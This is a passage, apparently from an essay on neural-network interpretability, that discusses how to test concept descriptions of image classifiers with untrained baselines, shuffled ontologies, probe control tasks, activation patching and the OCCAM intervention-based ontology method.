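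This reply rules out labels chosen by rolling dice, because labels that cluster like this carry information about the photograph, and that information partly agrees with the ontology. It doesn't rule out the bank of separate detectors, whose errors would also cluster. If visual categories are naturally hierarchical, the photographs already contain the hierarchy, and a network can follow it without representing its upper levels.

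The other reply is that a description can be apt without copying the inner process. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite give the example of a circle of radius 2, which is $x^2 + y^2 = 4$ in Cartesian coordinates and $r = 2$ in polar coordinates.

The comparison is helpful, but the two equations are equally good because they agree about every point in the plane. "Fish" and "fingers on green" agree only about certain photographs:

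| New photograph | Score for "tench" if the network detects fish | Score if it detects fingers on green |
|---|---|---|
| An angler holding up a tench | high | high |
| A tench under water | high | low |
| A hand holding a ball over a lawn | low | high |

So aptness can be tested too. "Fish" is an apt description of the network if it predicts how the network responds to new photographs, including unusual ones, even if no single neuron represents fish. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defends a similar view, in which an explanation is a simpler model of the network that has to provide answers to a stated set of questions about it, which can include what would happen if someone changed the network's activity. A description that only has to fit the photograph at hand hasn't been tested on any of these questions.

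### Untrained networks and shuffled ontologies

That title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests.

Interpretability methods can fail in the same way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a version of the language model BERT with random weights instead of trained ones. This model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and a simple classifier trained on its activations could still predict to some degree whether a sentence was positive. The model had learned nothing, but its activations still depended on the words in each sentence, so the classifier could learn from the activations.

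The remedy is to run the same method on a trained network and an untrained copy and report the difference. For trained readers, this removes some false discoveries and makes the remaining effects much smaller. In finer versions of the test, randomizing one block of layers shows whether that block matters, and using a copy saved early in training shows when a concept became readable. For the train drawings, untrained copies of the three main networks would show how much of the mapping networks' accuracy came from the main networks' training and how much from their design.

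Shuffling the ontology instead tests whether the network's outputs fit this particular grouping of labels. The program keeps the shape of the hierarchy but assigns the labels to its positions at random. The husky photograph scored 0.34 for "beagle" and 0.30 for "husky", so "dog", which covers those two labels in the real ontology, scores 0.64. The 15 possible pairs of the six labels have an average score of 0.33, and the real pair has the highest. A random pair would be the highest one time in 15, so one photograph is weak evidence, but a few hundred would be enough to decide.

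*Making Better Mistakes* (2019) contains the closest existing experiment, which shuffled the hierarchy used for training, not for description. Networks were trained to keep their mistakes close to the right answer in a hierarchy. When the hierarchy was random, the mistakes were significantly further from the right answer, as measured in that same hierarchy. The real hierarchies evidently suit the photographs better than arbitrary ones do. In some settings, though, the networks trained with the random hierarchy got slightly more top labels right.

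A network could pass this test without representing dogs, just by confusing breeds that look alike. A harder test would compare WordNet with a hierarchy built from simple visual similarity, such as colour and outline. If WordNet's groups predicted the network's scores better than the visual groups did, simple visual similarity couldn't fully explain the scores.

### Control tasks for trained readers

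A mapping network might succeed because it is a capable learner. To check, one can give it a control task, which is a concept with no meaning. Toss a coin for each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, call the labels that come up heads "blips", and train a second reader to tell blips from everything else. Then compare the two:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}(\text{mammal}) - \text{accuracy}(\text{blip})$$

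The control matters a great deal near the output of a good classifier. Take ResNet, whose top label is right 77.11% of the time. A program could simply look up whether the top label is a blip. It would be right whenever the label is right, and about half the time otherwise:

$$0.771 + 0.229 \times 0.5 \approx 0.89$$

A probe on the last layer can detect even a made-up concept with about 89% accuracy. Detecting "animal" there with the same accuracy therefore shows only that ResNet separates the 1,000 labels.

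Holding out some labels makes the test stricter. The "mammal" reader is trained on photographs from half the mammal and non-mammal labels, then tested on photographs from the other half. For blips, accuracy on the held-out labels should fall to about 50%, because nothing connects the held-out blips to those used in training. If the mammal reader does well, the network's activations must have something in common for mammals in general. That common feature could still be fur, so the held-out labels should include some hairless mammals and some furry toys.

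Tan and colleagues' linear classifiers would benefit from the same check. Some of them received only a species' name and were almost perfectly consistent in the deeper layers. A linear classifier with enough inputs can learn from its training examples which order each name belongs to, and it could learn an invented taxonomy the same way.

### Removing a cue and watching the score

All these tests measure what can be read from the network or what its outputs look like. Finding out what the network uses requires an intervention. For the tench, that means editing the hand out of the image and checking whether the tench score falls.

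Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, study what happens when the change is made inside the network instead. They run a classifier twice, on a photograph $x$ and on a copy $x'$ with one cue removed, such as the water behind a bird. Then they take the first run and, at one layer, replace the activations at the cue's location with those from the second run. If $z$ is the raw score of the original top label and $z_l$ its value after the replacement at layer $l$, the share of the cue's effect that the replacement undoes is

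$$W_l = \frac{z(x) - z_l}{z(x) - z(x')}$$

Suppose the score is 9 with the water and 5 without it. If replacing the activations in an early layer gives a score of 5.4, then $W_l = 0.9$ and nearly all of the water's effect is gone. If the same replacement in a late layer gives 8.6, then $W_l = 0.1$.

Wang and Lu find that, usually, the cue's traces first spread beyond its original location, and some layers later, replacing the activity at that location hardly changes the score, because the network by then depends on the cue through activity elsewhere. A researcher who tried only a late layer might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the water.

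Redundancy can also hide a cue. If a network can recognize a tench from either the fish or the hand, removing only one may barely change the output. A change in output is therefore better evidence that the network uses a cue than no change is evidence that it doesn't.

General concepts are harder to remove than objects. An editor can cut an ox out of a photograph, but can't cut out "mammal" and leave the ox. To test whether the network uses "mammal", one would have to find the part of the activations that encodes it, remove that part, and check whether the scores of all the mammal labels fall while the others stay the same.

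### An ontology built from interventions

Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, reverse the usual order. They don't start with an ontology and map a network onto it. They remove objects from photographs, measure the effect on the classifier, and build an ontology from the measurements. Their method needs only the classifier's output scores:

1. A multimodal language model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, lists concepts for the photograph, such as "eye", "beak", "feathers" and "macaw".
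2. SAM3, a program that finds regions from text, marks the pixels that belong to each concept. The method drops concepts for which SAM3 finds nothing.
3. LaMa, a program that fills gaps in pictures, removes one concept at a time and paints in a background.
4. The classifier processes each edited photograph. The contribution of concept $k$ is the fall in the score of the original top label $\hat y$, or $s_k = f_{\hat y}(x) - f_{\hat y}(\tilde x_k)$.
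5. The ontology stores every class, image, concept and measurement, so that a query can return, for example, the average fall for "beak" over all photographs labelled "macaw".

Russo and colleagues compared it with CE-FAM, an earlier method that needs access to the network's internal activity, on 15,380 photographs per network. The table shows the percentage by which the score fell when they removed the concepts each method found.

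| Network | Average concept, CE-FAM | Average concept, OCCAM | Most important concept, CE-FAM | Most important concept, OCCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 44% | 47% | 84% | 94% |
| ResNet18 | 49% | 52% | 88% | 96% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46% | 50% | 87% | 96% |

OCCAM also found usable concepts for 99.6% of photographs, against 82.0% for CE-FAM.

The large falls in score are less impressive than they look. Russo and colleagues excluded only regions that covered at least 99% of the picture, so the most important concept may often be the whole object. Almost any classifier's score for "macaw" will fall if the macaw is removed. The measure also counts a rise in the score as zero. If harmless edits raised the score by 5% half the time and lowered it by 5% the other half, the average fall would be 2.5%, not zero. Removing a random region of the same size would be a useful control. Russo and colleagues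 show that the edited photographs, as a collection, are statistically very similar to the originals, which makes it less likely that crude editing caused the falls.

Size also affects how to interpret the ontology. In Russo and colleagues' example, a language model queried it and reported that the classifier relied most on "high-level category cues" such as parrot, avian, tropical bird and macaw, and very little on the beak and eyes. But the regions for "parrot", "avian" and "macaw" presumably all cover the same bird. Removing the bird under three names doesn't show that the classifier has three concepts, or that it relies more on broad ones.

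In a further experiment that adjusted for size, Russo and colleagues found the three most influential concepts for each of five models that match images with text, and removed them from the photographs. Accuracy for one version of CLIP fell from 0.69 to 0.23 after they removed one concept, and to 0.07 after three. For SigLIP, a similar model, it fell from 0.78 to 0.29 and then to 0.14. In the volleyball photographs, all the models depended on hair, two of them on smiling faces, and SigLIP on "youth". An ontology of ImageNet's labels would leave out cues like these, and OCCAM found them without anyone first having to record a link between hair and volleyball.

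"Youth" also shows the method's main weakness. An edit can't remove youth from a photograph and leave the player, so this one must have removed some or all of a young person. Gemma supplied the word for an effect measured from SigLIP. Another language model might have labeled the same region "athlete" or "woman", and the ontology would have recorded a different concept with the same effect.

To test the ontology, Russo and colleagues had a language model write reports about five classes from plain summaries of the measurements, from a structured file, and by querying the ontology. Four other language models and 30 people rated the reports from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.78 with the ontology, 4.31 with plain summaries and 4.23 with the structured file. The 30 people preferred the ontology by a smaller margin, 4.70 to 4.55. The judges compared the reports with a set of images, so their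 ratings measure how plausible the reports are. Whether a report is faithful depends on the measurements behind it.

OCCAM can only measure what Gemma proposes. It would probably detect the angler's fingers, since a hand is easy to see and name. It would miss a cue that people have no word for, such as a faint texture. Freiesleben thinks networks probably learn some concepts that people don't have.
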